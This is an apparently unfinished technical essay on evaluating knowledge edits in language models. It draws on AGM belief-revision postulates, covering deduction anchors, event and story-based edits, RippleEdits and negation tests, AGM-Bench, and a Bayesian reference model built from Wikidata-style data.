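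Denials often cause the same trouble. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new home could be almost anywhere. A triple such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) gives a replacement but leaves out how the change came about. Many consequences depend on that, including whether the belief about the 1889 Paris fair survives. A triple has a single set of consequences only if the beliefs the model keeps are enough to answer every question the new fact raises.

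Far-fetched edits are worse because they conflict with many beliefs at once. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under such a law, the period of a circular orbit is proportional to the square of the planet's distance from the Sun, instead of the distance to the power 1.5. We can set the strength of gravity so that Earth's year is still 365 days. But Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun, so its year would last 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9. To keep Mars's year as well, we would have to change its distance. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so we would have to explain why the planets are still there.

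Writing down general rules doesn't remove the problem. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that updates a graph of facts governed by such rules. When a change would break a rule, there may be two consistent repairs, such as replacing an object's old classification or refusing the change. The rules don't determine which repair to make, so somebody has to supply a policy. The system detects the contradiction instead of silently repairing it. An editing tool could do the same and ask the editor which beliefs to keep.

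### The deduction anchor

*EVEDIT* formally represents the missing information. It starts from a knowledge set K, the set of sentences that a model treats as true. It defines a model as knowing a fact if the model gives the right completion to a prompt with probability at least 1 − ε. Because ε is below 0.5, two different answers to the same prompt can't both count as known.

An edit E comes with a deduction anchor A, the part of K that stays fixed. The editing boundary is Cn(A ∪ E), which is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. The model discards the set D of old beliefs that the boundary contradicts, adds the edit, and draws the consequences:

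D = { p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ Cn(A ∪ E) }

K′ = Cn((K \ D) ∪ E)

There is one condition. Nothing that follows from the retained beliefs, K \ D, may contradict the boundary.

In the tower example, suppose the anchor contains "Rome is in Italy" and the rule about cities and countries. The boundary then includes "the tower is in Italy", so the model discards both "the tower is in Paris" and "the tower is in France".

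*EVEDIT* proves that two simple choices of anchor break the condition. To see why, suppose the model believes both p, "the tower is in France", and q, which combines "Rome is in Italy" with the rule. The edit "the tower is in Rome" is consistent with p and q separately but contradicts them together.

With an empty anchor, the model discards only what the edit refutes by itself. It therefore keeps p and q, which together imply that the tower is not in Rome. Adding the edit produces a contradiction, so K′ contains every sentence.

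The other simple choice is to hold fixed every belief that the edit doesn't refute by itself. Then p and q are both in the anchor, so the anchor contradicts the edit and the boundary contains every sentence. *EVEDIT* concludes that the edited knowledge contains every sentence here too. But the boundary contradicts every old belief, so by the paper's own definition the model discards all of K and keeps only the edit and its consequences, like the forgetful agent that the AGM postulates allow.

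*EVEDIT* attributes the empty anchor to most earlier work and the maximal anchor to Cohen and colleagues. The second attribution seems unfair. Their transitivity test requires "the tower is in France" to change, so they can't be holding that statement fixed.

### What AGM theory adds

AGM theory avoids both failures because its selection function chooses among whole sets of beliefs, called remainders, rather than among individual beliefs.

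An anchor that meets *EVEDIT*'s condition picks out exactly one remainder. The condition makes the retained beliefs compatible with the anchor and the edit. Every discarded belief contradicts them, and the retained beliefs include the anchor, so the model can't restore any discarded belief without contradiction. The retained set is therefore as large as it can be.

*EVEDIT*'s proof that a suitable anchor exists also builds a remainder. It goes through a list of the model's beliefs and keeps each one that is compatible with the edit and the beliefs already kept. The tower ends up in Italy if "Rome is in Italy" and the rule come early in the list, but Rome ends up in France if "the tower is in France" and the rule come first. The order of the list therefore determines which anchor results, just as an entrenchment ordering would.

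As we saw earlier, if K is closed under deduction, picking one remainder leaves the edited model with a belief about every question. AGM theory can avoid this by choosing several remainders, but *EVEDIT*'s definition can't, because it retains any belief that the boundary leaves undecided. If the anchor doesn't settle which of p and q is false, the model keeps both and its beliefs become inconsistent.

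The assumption that K is closed also makes the two results look more general than they are. Any closed set that contains "the tower is not in Rome" also contains the two earlier conditionals, "if the tower is in Rome, it is open on Mondays" and "if the tower is in Rome, it is closed on Mondays". The edit is consistent with each conditional alone but not with both, so both simple anchors fail. The same argument applies to any edit that contradicts an old belief and leaves some question open, even if the edited fact is unconnected to anything else.

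*EVEDIT* concedes that closure may hold only approximately for current models. If K contains only the five beliefs about the tower listed at the start, the edit contradicts only "the tower is in Paris", and the other four are compatible with it. Both simple anchors then work, but both fail if we add "the tower is in France" to the list. So the results matter for language models mainly because models often store the consequences of a fact separately.

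### Event descriptions

*EVEDIT* describes an event that would make the new fact true, instead of listing an anchor. GPT-3.5 discarded about 7,000 of the 21,918 edits in CounterFact because they couldn't happen as future events, and wrote a short event description for each of the rest. For example, an edit that changes Toko Yasuda's instrument from the violin to the piano becomes a story in which the musician plays the violin professionally until 2023, discovers the piano in 2024 and prepares for a concert in 2025.

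The description makes the edit an update, so it leaves her years as a violinist unchanged. The filtering also removes many of the far-fetched edits, which need a description most.

GPT-3.5 also determined the consequences by writing five questions and answers for each event. One of the five questions can't be answered from the description, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practised, so its correct answer is "I don't know". That answer is sensible, but it doesn't fit a framework in which the edited model has a belief about everything.

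*EVEDIT* predicts that a contradictory edit will make a model uncertain, because the model can't give high probability to two conflicting answers at once. To test this, the researchers stated in the prompt that one city is near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city is in. The models became less certain, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. But uncertainty may be the right response, since someone who is told that Tokyo is near Paris should be less sure which country Tokyo is in.

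Giving the model the event description instead of the bare fact generally made it more certain of its answers, even on questions written from the bare fact alone. This doesn't show that the answers were right, so the researchers also measured how well they agreed with the event. They used an automatic consistency score with Llama-2-7B-chat, and these are the results for questions that the description settles:

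| Method | Consistency, one event | Consistency, 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| ROME, with the event split into triples | 0.344 | Not tested |
| Event in the prompt | 0.739 | Not tested |
| Finetuning on the descriptions | Not reported | 0.322 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.517 |

In Self-Edit, *EVEDIT*'s own method, the unedited model writes questions about an event and answers them with the event's description in its prompt. Finetuning then trains the model to recite the description before answering. So a good description helped only when the method could use it. Self-Edit also did badly on questions that the descriptions leave open. It answered "I don't know" to 32% of them, and only 30% of its "I don't know" answers were to such questions.

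### Background stories

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 write a short news report for each new fact. Their instructions to Gemini largely determined whether the edit was a correction or an update. For realistic changes, they asked Gemini to explain how the new situation came about. In one report, Google's parent company makes New York its headquarters after a restructuring and keeps its old campus as a technology hub. For false facts from existing datasets, they told Gemini to treat each fact as newly discovered. In the report that baseball comes from Japan, archaeologists find rulebooks from 1630.

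The model then wrote questions whose answers depend on both the new fact and something it had already learned. A copy of the model answered them with the story in its prompt, and Gao and colleagues trained another copy to give the same answers, usually without the story. Gemini therefore generated the circumstances, and the unedited model inferred their consequences.

MQuAKE-CF is a set of false edits with questions that take several steps to answer. Qwen3-32B answered 83.0% of these questions correctly when it reasoned in writing, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit and 27.1% for ordinary finetuning on direct questions. The stories account for only part of this difference, because training with stories but only direct questions gave a score of 60.8%.

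Gao and colleagues also found that stories gave better results than bare facts on every dataset and with every method they compared. When the model had only a bare fact in its prompt, its reasoning sometimes described the fact as something the user wanted it to accept despite real-world knowledge. Training on that reasoning taught the model to treat the fact as temporary, which is closer to supposition than belief. So a story can help both by settling consequences and by making the new fact look like something to believe.

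Stories didn't fully solve the problem of far-fetched edits. When Gao and colleagues trained the model only on final answers, it scored 89.0% on MQuAKE-CF when it answered directly but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case, the model recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional, and returned to its old belief. Training on written reasoning as well made this less common.

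A story also changes more than the editor asked for. The report about baseball adds that Dutch traders took the game to the United States, so a model that believes the report acquires that false belief too. The test questions for MQuAKE-CF come from the original dataset, so they don't check whether the model got the circumstances in the story right.

### Longer scenarios

For synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues start from a description several paragraphs long, which they call a universe context, that includes background, supporting arguments and possible implications of the false claim. They say the extra detail helps settle ripple effects that the claim leaves open. For a false claim about gravity, the description can specify whether the length of Earth's year changes or some mechanism preserves it.

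Writing the consequences into the edit request gives an editor the most control over them, but the study's tests don't measure how well that control works. Claude judges whether each answer better fits the false claim or the true one, and the researchers skip ambiguous answers. This is a reasonable test of whether a model uses the claim. But a model could use the inverse cube law of gravity and still give a length for the year that contradicts the scenario.

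Finetuning on documents also doesn't reliably teach a model how to treat the claims in them. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) finetuned a Qwen model on documents about invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres. The documents repeatedly warned that the claims were false, but the average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents presented the claims as fiction or came from an unreliable source. Adding the correct fact, such as the real winner's name, still left the rate at 39.9%.

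An editor who wants a model to suppose a claim without believing it therefore shouldn't train it on documents that introduce the claim with "suppose". Putting the claim in the prompt is safer, because the same models recognized that it was false there.

### Scoring what the request settles

Even a long scenario leaves some questions open. A cautious tester can list the revisions that the request allows and require only the answers that they all share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a change with several admissible outcomes indeterministic. If the admissible outcomes are the belief sets R₁ to Rₙ, the required answers are those in

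R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

We can't count every AGM revision as admissible. The forgetful agent's revision is one of them, and it keeps only the new fact and its consequences, so the revisions would have nothing else in common. The tester couldn't even require the model to place the tower in Italy, because that also depends on the belief that Rome is in Italy. The request must therefore list the beliefs that every admissible revision keeps.

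Where the admissible revisions disagree, the tester should accept "I don't know" or any answer that one of them gives. After the edit about Obama and Trudeau, for example, "American" and "Canadian" are both acceptable answers for either man. But a model unaffected by the edit would answer "American" for Obama and "Canadian" for Trudeau, and would pass if the tester scored each question separately. The tester should therefore check that at least one admissible revision is consistent with all of the model's answers together. The tester should also require the answer that the two men have the same nationality, because every admissible revision includes that.

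"I don't know" is acceptable only if the request and the fixed beliefs together leave the question open. A description of the tower's move might not mention the tower's height, but the model should still be able to give it. The tester should also report how many questions were open, because a vague request is easier to satisfy than a precise one.

An editor can find the questions a request leaves open by writing two quite different stories that both satisfy it, then answering the test questions under each. If the answers differ on something that matters, the editor should add a line to the request to settle it.

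### The tower request in full

Here is one way to write the Eiffel Tower edit. The details are invented, and another editor could choose differently.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| New fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome |
| Reading | Update: "Paris" was the right answer until the move |
| Date | Workers took the tower down in 2025 and reopened it in Rome on 1 May 2026 |
| Source | The developer authorizes the edit; the documents cite announcements by both cities |
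| Fixed beliefs | Ordinary facts about Rome, including that it is in Italy; the rule about cities and countries; the tower's height; its history before 2025; the Louvre's location |
| Beliefs to give up | The tower is now in Paris; the tower is now in France |
| Moves with the tower | Its restaurant, Le Jules Verne |
| Left open | Who owns the tower now, and why Paris agreed to the move |

The fixed beliefs are the deduction anchor. They exclude three of the four outcomes that we started with, leaving only the one where the tower is in Italy and its connection to the Paris fair still stands. The tester can then write the answer key before anyone edits the model:

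| Question | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | Italy |
| Which river runs through the tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Which city's fair did Eiffel's company build it for? | Paris |
| Where is Le Jules Verne? | Rome |
| How tall is the tower? | The same answer as before the edit |
| Who owns the tower? | Paris, Rome, another owner, or "I don't know" |
| Why did Paris agree to the move? | Any reason that fits the other answers, or "I don't know" |

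The model's answers are inconsistent if one states that Paris still owns the tower and another states that Paris agreed to the move because Rome bought the tower.

A method such as ROME can use only the first line of the request, or a few more lines if the editor turns them into separate triples. A prompt or a set of training documents can include the whole request. The answer key is the same for every method, so a tester can compare them fairly.

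The questions about the tower's height and the Louvre are as important as those about Italy. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that the smaller model did better on related beliefs but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger model preserved those more reliably. A tester who checked only one of these groups would therefore rank the models differently depending on which group it was.

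## Testing an edited model against the revision postulates

The answer key for the tower edit works for only one request, but the AGM postulates apply to every revision, so a tester might hope to grade an editing method against them. Of the usual scores, only efficacy comes close to measuring what a postulate requires.

| Common score | Nearest postulate | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Success | A close match, except that many testers accept less than a belief in the new fact |
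| Paraphrase generalization | Extensionality | The score covers many questions to one edited model. The postulate compares two models edited with equivalent requests. |
| Ripple tests | Closure | The tests sample a few consequences and take the other premises for granted |
| Locality | Inclusion and Vacuity | These postulates require nothing when the new fact contradicts old beliefs |
| No common score | Consistency | The tester has to ask about a claim and its negation |
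| No common score | Superexpansion and Subexpansion | The tester has to compare one edit by "p and q" with an edit in two steps |

Testing can estimate how often an editing method breaks a postulate. It can't prove that the method satisfies the postulate, because a postulate must hold in every case and a score is an average over many edits.

### Success and Extensionality

To test Success, the tester asks the edited model for the new fact and lets it answer freely. Many evaluations use a weaker test. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. An edit from "Paris" to "Rome" passes if "Rome" has a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1%, although the model will nearly always output something else. Paraphrase generalization is a stricter test of Success that asks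 for the new fact in several wordings.

Extensionality concerns the wording of the edit request, not the wording of the test questions. To test it, the tester edits one copy of the original model with "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and another with "Rome is the city that contains the Eiffel Tower", then asks both copies the same long list of questions and counts the disagreements. Because some editing methods involve randomness, it also helps to make one of the edits on two fresh copies and count how often they disagree when the wording is the same.

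ROME would probably do badly on this test, because the first request changes the lookup-table entry for the tower and the second changes the entry for Rome. Editing the tower's entry can leave the link from city to tower unchanged.

A method that never changed the model would satisfy Extensionality perfectly, because both copies would remain identical. A good result on Extensionality therefore means little unless the method also does well on Success.

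### Closure and the RippleEdits scores

Closure requires the edited model to believe whatever follows from its own beliefs, so a tester has to ask the edited model about the premises as well as the conclusion. Suppose the model accepts that anything in a city is also in that city's country. If it places the tower in Rome and Rome in Italy, but doesn't place the tower in Italy, it breaks Closure. If it places both Rome and the tower in France, it gets the ripple question about the tower's country wrong but doesn't break Closure.

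Cohen and colleagues check only part of this in RippleEdits, their benchmark of ripple effects. They score only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model knew before the edit. The edit may have changed those facts too.

The tester must also decide how confident a model has to be before its answer counts as a belief. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) includes an example with four equally likely worlds and a threshold of 75%, which works like a raffle where one of four tickets will win. At that threshold, a model that gives each ticket a 25% chance of winning counts as believing that each ticket will lose and that one of them will win. Its probabilities are coherent, but its beliefs can't all be true, and it doesn't believe everything that follows from them.

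A fairer test allows for uncertainty. If a model's probabilities are coherent, its uncertainty about a conclusion can't exceed its total uncertainty about the premises. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the tower being in Rome, 0.98 to Rome being in Italy, and 0.99 to the rule. The uncertainties add up to 0.08, so it should assign a probability of at least 0.92 to the tower being in Italy. The tester can count anything lower as a failure.

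Three of the six RippleEdits criteria concern Closure, namely logical generalization and the two kinds of composition. Aliasing is closer to Success, since "La Tour Eiffel" is another name for the Eiffel Tower. Preservation is a small test of Vacuity, and relation specificity is a kind of locality.

Scores on these criteria are still low. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested ten methods on 839 edits about well-known subjects. Their own method, JNO, plans the changes to a fact and its neighbours together and declines edits that look too risky. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

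| Score | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested answer | 96.3% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 53.8% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Aliases | 58.2% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 36.1% | 55.7% | 72.4% |

Even these scores are inflated, because Huang and colleagues added related facts to every request and all the methods edited those facts as well. The scores therefore don't measure how many consequences a model works out from one new fact.

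*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120 edits from the same part of the benchmark. After ROME edits to Llama 2 7B, the model gave the requested answer 99% of the time. It answered 20% of questions that combine the edited fact with a fact about the new object, such as which river runs through the tower's city. It answered 4% of questions that start from another subject and reach the edited fact second, such as one about the best-known tower by Eiffel's company.

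Zhang and colleagues' work on two-step questions led us to expect this pattern, but the evidence is mixed. In the original RippleEdits results for GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on both kinds of question. Cao and colleagues tested two methods in Llama 2 that steer the model's internal states while it runs instead of changing its weights, and both did better on the second kind.

A ripple score counts wrong answers the same even when they violate different postulates. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer, with a phrase such as "a mystery", in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in the other 34.5%. If the model still believes the other premises, an old answer violates Consistency because it contradicts the model's new beliefs, while declining to answer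 violates only Closure because it leaves out a consequence.

### Consistency and the shortcut study

A model can pass every test so far and still affirm the opposite of the new fact. To test Consistency, the tester asks the model whether the tower is in Rome, whether it is *not* in Rome, and whether it is in Paris. The tester should also look for contradictions among three or more answers, as when a model puts the tower in Rome, Rome in Italy and the tower in France.

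Liu and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on two models, with nine methods descended from ROME. One of their edits makes English, not French, the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. They then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing the model with the statement that her language is *not* English and then asking what it is. The table gives the share of tests in which Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, produced the word in the edit ("English" in this example):

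| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (multiple edits) | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

The last two columns should be close to zero. On CounterFact, the first two columns add up to 168.7%, so for at least 68.7% of the edits, the model completed both "is" and "is not" with the same word.

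Liu and colleagues argue that the edits exploit shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone flips a network's output by making a tiny, meaningless change to its input. Both methods search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, without using examples of when not to produce it. An edit could therefore associate "Darrieux" with "English" without changing what the model represents about her.

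This is plausible because these methods change what the model retrieves at the last part of the subject's name. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so at that point they have not yet reached "is" or "is not", and they retrieve the same thing in both cases. Only later steps can take the "not" into account. A negation before the name, as in "It is false that Danielle Darrieux...", could change what the model retrieves, so a tester should try both positions.

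A second test in the study supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues asked an edited Qwen2.5 7B model to judge whether the new fact, written as a full sentence, was true or false. After edits with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once, the model gave the requested answer for 93.4% of the CounterFact edits but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. None of the nine methods scored higher on this dataset. Guessing would score 50%, so the models mostly judged the new facts false.

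The study's conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, the negated prompt rarely produced the new answer. On MQuAKE, the EMMET method scored 74.1% on the true-or-false questions, compared with 38.2% on the direct ones. Liu and colleagues also made 2,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100, so some of the failures may come from accumulated damage. To attribute a failure to a particular edit, a tester should make that edit alone. The tester should also run the negated prompts on the unedited model, in case it already answers them as if "not" were missing.

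### Edits that contradict nothing

Inclusion and Vacuity constrain an edit only when the new fact is compatible with the old beliefs. Suppose the model has no belief about whether the tower is open on Mondays, and an edit adds that it is. The tester can ask the same long list of questions before and after the edit and examine every change. New answers that don't follow from the old beliefs and the new fact violate Inclusion, and lost answers violate Vacuity.

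The preservation test in RippleEdits (Cohen et al.) is a lenient version of Vacuity. After an edit adds a sibling for Prince, the test accepts an answer that names any one of his earlier siblings, whereas Vacuity requires the model to keep them all.

The reversed edits in the shortcut study are a much harsher test of Vacuity, though Liu and colleagues don't describe them that way. A model that believes Darrieux's native language is French already believes it isn't English, so an edit stating that it isn't English should change nothing. With AlphaEdit, 83.0% of such edits on CounterFact made the model produce the answer that the edit denied, which also violates Success.

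We also need compatible facts to test the last two postulates, because "adding" a sentence is an expansion and editing methods have no such operation. If q is compatible with the model's beliefs, Inclusion and Vacuity make revising by q the same as adding it, so the tester can use a second edit:

1. Edit one copy of the model with "the tower is in Rome and open on Mondays".
2. Edit another copy with "the tower is in Rome" and check that it doesn't now believe that the tower is closed on Mondays.
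3. Edit the second copy again with "the tower is open on Mondays".
4. Compare the two copies' answers to the same questions.

The method breaks Superexpansion if the first copy has beliefs that the second lacks, and Subexpansion if the second has beliefs that the first lacks. This assumes the method passed the tests for Inclusion and Vacuity, because otherwise the second edit may have done more than add a sentence.

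ROME might well fail because it keeps one table entry per subject, so the edit about Mondays replaces the entry written by the edit about Rome. The search for the new entry does nothing to preserve the tower's new location.

### Full meet revision

Most edits that people test contradict an old belief, so Inclusion and Vacuity don't constrain them. The other six postulates don't supply the missing constraints.

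The forgetful agent from earlier sections satisfies all eight. It uses what theorists call full meet revision, in which the selection function picks every remainder. With closed belief sets, this comes to

K ∗ p = K + p if ¬p ∉ K, and K ∗ p = Cn(p) if ¬p ∈ K

We can check the postulates directly:

- **Closure, Success and Inclusion:** both results contain all their own consequences, contain p, and lie within K + p.
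- **Vacuity:** this is the first half of the definition.
- **Consistency:** K + p is consistent if K doesn't contain ¬p, and Cn(p) is consistent if p is.
- **Extensionality:** equivalent sentences fall under the same half of the definition and have the same consequences.
- **Superexpansion and Subexpansion:** these compare K ∗ (p & q) with (K ∗ p) + q. If K is compatible with "p and q", both are K + (p & q). If K rules out p, both are Cn(p & q). If K allows p but rules out "p and q", then K ∗ p contains ¬q. Subexpansion doesn't apply in that case, and Superexpansion holds because (K ∗ p) + q contains every sentence.

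A model edited in this way would believe that the tower is in Rome but would no longer know that the Louvre is in Paris or that Rome is in Italy. It would still pass every test based on the eight postulates. Aravanis reports that Hans Rott calls this kind of revision "amnesic". *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six basic postulates "much too permissive" on their own, but adding the two supplementary ones doesn't rule out amnesic revision either. Some postulates for repeated revision do rule it out, as *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) notes, but a tester can't apply those to a single edit.

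### Locality needs a principle of relevance

A locality test would detect the amnesic model, so it must rest on a principle that the postulates lack, that an edit should leave unrelated beliefs unchanged. Parikh's Axiom P and the Relevance postulate for belief bases are two versions of this principle. The tester has to supply a division into topics to apply Axiom P, and a list of the model's explicit beliefs to apply Relevance.

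Benchmarks supply this information in different ways, and they sometimes penalize changes that should happen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes CounterFact as checking that other subjects that share the old answer keep it. For the tower edit, the Louvre qualifies as one of these subjects because it is in Paris. Le Jules Verne, the restaurant inside the tower, also qualifies, so a model that correctly moved it to Rome would lose points.

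For each relation, Cohen and colleagues list by hand the other relations that depend on it. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, the person's siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. The model should leave the subject's facts for the rest of their 54 relations unchanged. If they left a dependent relation off a list, the benchmark would mark a correct change to it as an error. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which more distant facts an edit should affect.

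The right answer can also depend on what the model believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues point out that two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same information, and that editing research had not accounted for this. A model that is told the tower has moved should also relocate Le Jules Verne if it knows the restaurant is inside the tower, but has no reason to if it only knows the restaurant is in Paris. A tester should therefore ask the unedited model where the restaurant is before deciding which answer to expect.

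So a low locality score can have at least three causes. The edit may have damaged unrelated beliefs, the model may have changed in ways the tester failed to anticipate, or the model may have lacked the relevant facts to begin with. To rule out the third cause, Park and Jo compare locality with the score before the edit. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only facts that go from right to wrong. Across five methods on GPT-J, an average of 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. In samples from their lists, they judged about 97% of the labels marking RippleEdits facts as fixed to be correct, so mistaken labels can't explain most of the damage.

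### Revision in the prompt

Some benchmarks test belief revision without editing the weights, by giving the model premises in the prompt and then adding new information. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, Belief-R, in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*. They tested whether about 30 models would withdraw a conclusion when a further premise required it. Most models struggled, and those that were good at changing their conclusions often did worse when no change was necessary.

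Belief-R draws on the way people suppress earlier inferences, which doesn't always fit the AGM model. Suppose we believe that a tower is open and that visitors can climb it whenever it is open, so we conclude that visitors can climb it. We then learn that they can climb it if the stairs are clear. Many people would now be less sure of the conclusion, but the new premise contradicts nothing we believed, so Vacuity requires us to keep the conclusion.

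*AGM-Bench* (2026) is based directly on the postulates. Its 2,400 synthetic scenarios test Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a condition called Preservation, but not Closure. The seven models tested satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation.

In the AGM literature, "Preservation" can be another name for Vacuity, as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes, but *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately and explains Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs. In that sense it is a principle of relevance rather than one of the eight postulates, and the amnesic agent would violate it. It also differs from preservation in RippleEdits, which only concerns relations that can have several objects.

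*AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as minimal change, which could also mislead, because the postulate limits only what an agent may add, not what it may drop. A model that violates Inclusion in the strict sense has drawn an unsupported conclusion from information that was compatible with its premises. A model that forgets too much violates Vacuity or a principle of relevance instead.

The benchmark also tests repeated revision, using the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which constrain how one revision affects the next. Over several revisions, the models often kept information that a later statement had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

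These results apply fairly directly to in-context editing, which also puts the new fact in the prompt, though the wording of the prompt can change the task. Cohen and colleagues began their in-context edits with "Imagine that", which makes the new fact a supposition, while a revision benchmark presents new information as true.

The results carry over less well to edits that change the weights. In *AGM-Bench*, the premises are in the prompt, so the tester knows what the model is supposed to believe and can work out what each postulate requires. With a weight edit, the tester has to question the model to find out what it believed before the edit. The causes of failure also differ. A model that drops an unrelated premise from its prompt has reasoned badly, whereas a weight edit can damage an unrelated fact before any reasoning takes place, because that fact and the edited one share part of the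 network.

The two kinds of test are most useful together. A tester can put the tower's move in the prompt of the unedited model, make the same change to the weights of a copy, and ask both the same questions. If the model answers well with the move in its prompt but contradicts itself after the weight edit, the editing method is probably the cause. If it makes the same mistakes both times, a better editing method may not help.

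## Testing an edited model against a Bayesian reference

In the AGM model an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't, so an edit's only consequences are those that follow for certain, but many consequences that people care about are only likely. Suppose a language model has no information about a woman's career, and an edit adds that she trained at a school of architecture. It doesn't follow that she is an architect, so under Inclusion the model can't add that belief. But the model should now assign a higher probability to her being an architect, and a test of all-or-nothing beliefs would miss that change.

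It is hard to decide how much more likely. Suppose we learn that the newly discovered species is a vertebrate and have to update the probability that it is venomous. Most people don't know what share of vertebrates is venomous. Even the direction of the change isn't obvious, since nearly all spiders are venomous and hardly any birds are. Experts know more, but Hase and colleagues point out that they can reasonably disagree, because the answer also depends on undiscovered species. People are also bad at giving calibrated probabilities for very uncertain questions.

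Asking more people doesn't solve this. If half the annotators answer 5% and the other half 60%, the average is 32.5%, which none of them believes. A majority vote hides the disagreement, and a model trained on majority labels doesn't learn how uncertain people were.

### The raven paradox

Even a perfect panel of experts couldn't write one answer key for every model, because the right answer depends on what the model believed beforehand, as it did with the tower's restaurant. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple fits the second sentence, so seeing one should make us more confident of the first, yet it seems absurd to learn about ravens by looking at apples.

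In the solution they adopt, how strongly a green apple supports "all ravens are black" depends on how many objects we have yet to observe. Suppose every raven so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unobserved. If it turns out to be a green apple, we can be certain that all ravens are black. If millions of objects remain unobserved, one green apple is almost no evidence for that.

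Suppose we give credence 1/2 to all ravens being black and 1/2 to exactly one of the N unobserved objects being a raven of another colour. We pick one of these objects at random and learn only that it isn't a raven of another colour. By Bayes' theorem, our credence that all ravens are black rises from 1/2 to N/(2N − 1). That is 1 if N is 1, about 0.67 if N is 2, and 0.50000025 if N is a million.

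The right change therefore depends on a background belief about N. An edited model that draws a strange conclusion may have revised its beliefs badly, or may have revised them well from unusual background beliefs. A tester can question the model about some of these beliefs, but nobody can list everything a large model has absorbed from the web. So Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they control all the evidence.

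### An artificial world built from Wikidata

They took ten relations from Wikidata and arranged them in pairs, so that one property of a subject makes another property likely:

| Property | What it makes likely |
|---|---|
| Place of education | Occupation |
| Place of birth | Citizenship |
| Playing position | Sports team |
| Sport | Time zone |
| Kind of thing | Country |

A program then wrote simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". For each of 100,000 facts, it drew ten sentences at random. At least six named the same object, which counts as the true one, and the other sentences could be wrong. About a fifth of the facts depend on another fact about the same subject, and a model can only memorize the rest. The program also wrote sentences that call a claim true or false, and sentences containing "and", "or" and "not". The corpus has 2.4 million sentences,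 or 204 million tokens.

Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this corpus for five passes. It memorized more than 90% of the facts.

They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus to serve as the reference model, an ideal reasoner whose credences count as the correct answers. For each subject and relation, the reference model counts how often each object appears, starting with one imaginary observation of every possible object. Statisticians call this a Categorical–Dirichlet model. If there are K possible objects, and object o accounts for n of the N observations, then

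P(o) = (1 + n) / (K + N)

For a dependent property such as occupation, the reference model averages over the schools a person may have attended:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school)

The Bayesian reference estimates P(job | school) by pooling the evidence about everyone who attended the school. When the corpus gives more than one school for a person, the 
evidence about that person's job is split between the schools. For example, if 80% of the sentences about Arthur Green's school place him at Harvard and 20% at Yale, 80% of the evidence about his job counts towards the estimate for Harvard and 20% towards the estimate for Yale.

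The reference model represents an edit as extra observations. The number of observations is the edit's weight, which expresses the strength of the evidence for the new fact. Most editing benchmarks treat the new fact as certain, but with weights an editor could give a rumour a weight of 2 and an official record a weight of 1,000.

### One edit worked by hand

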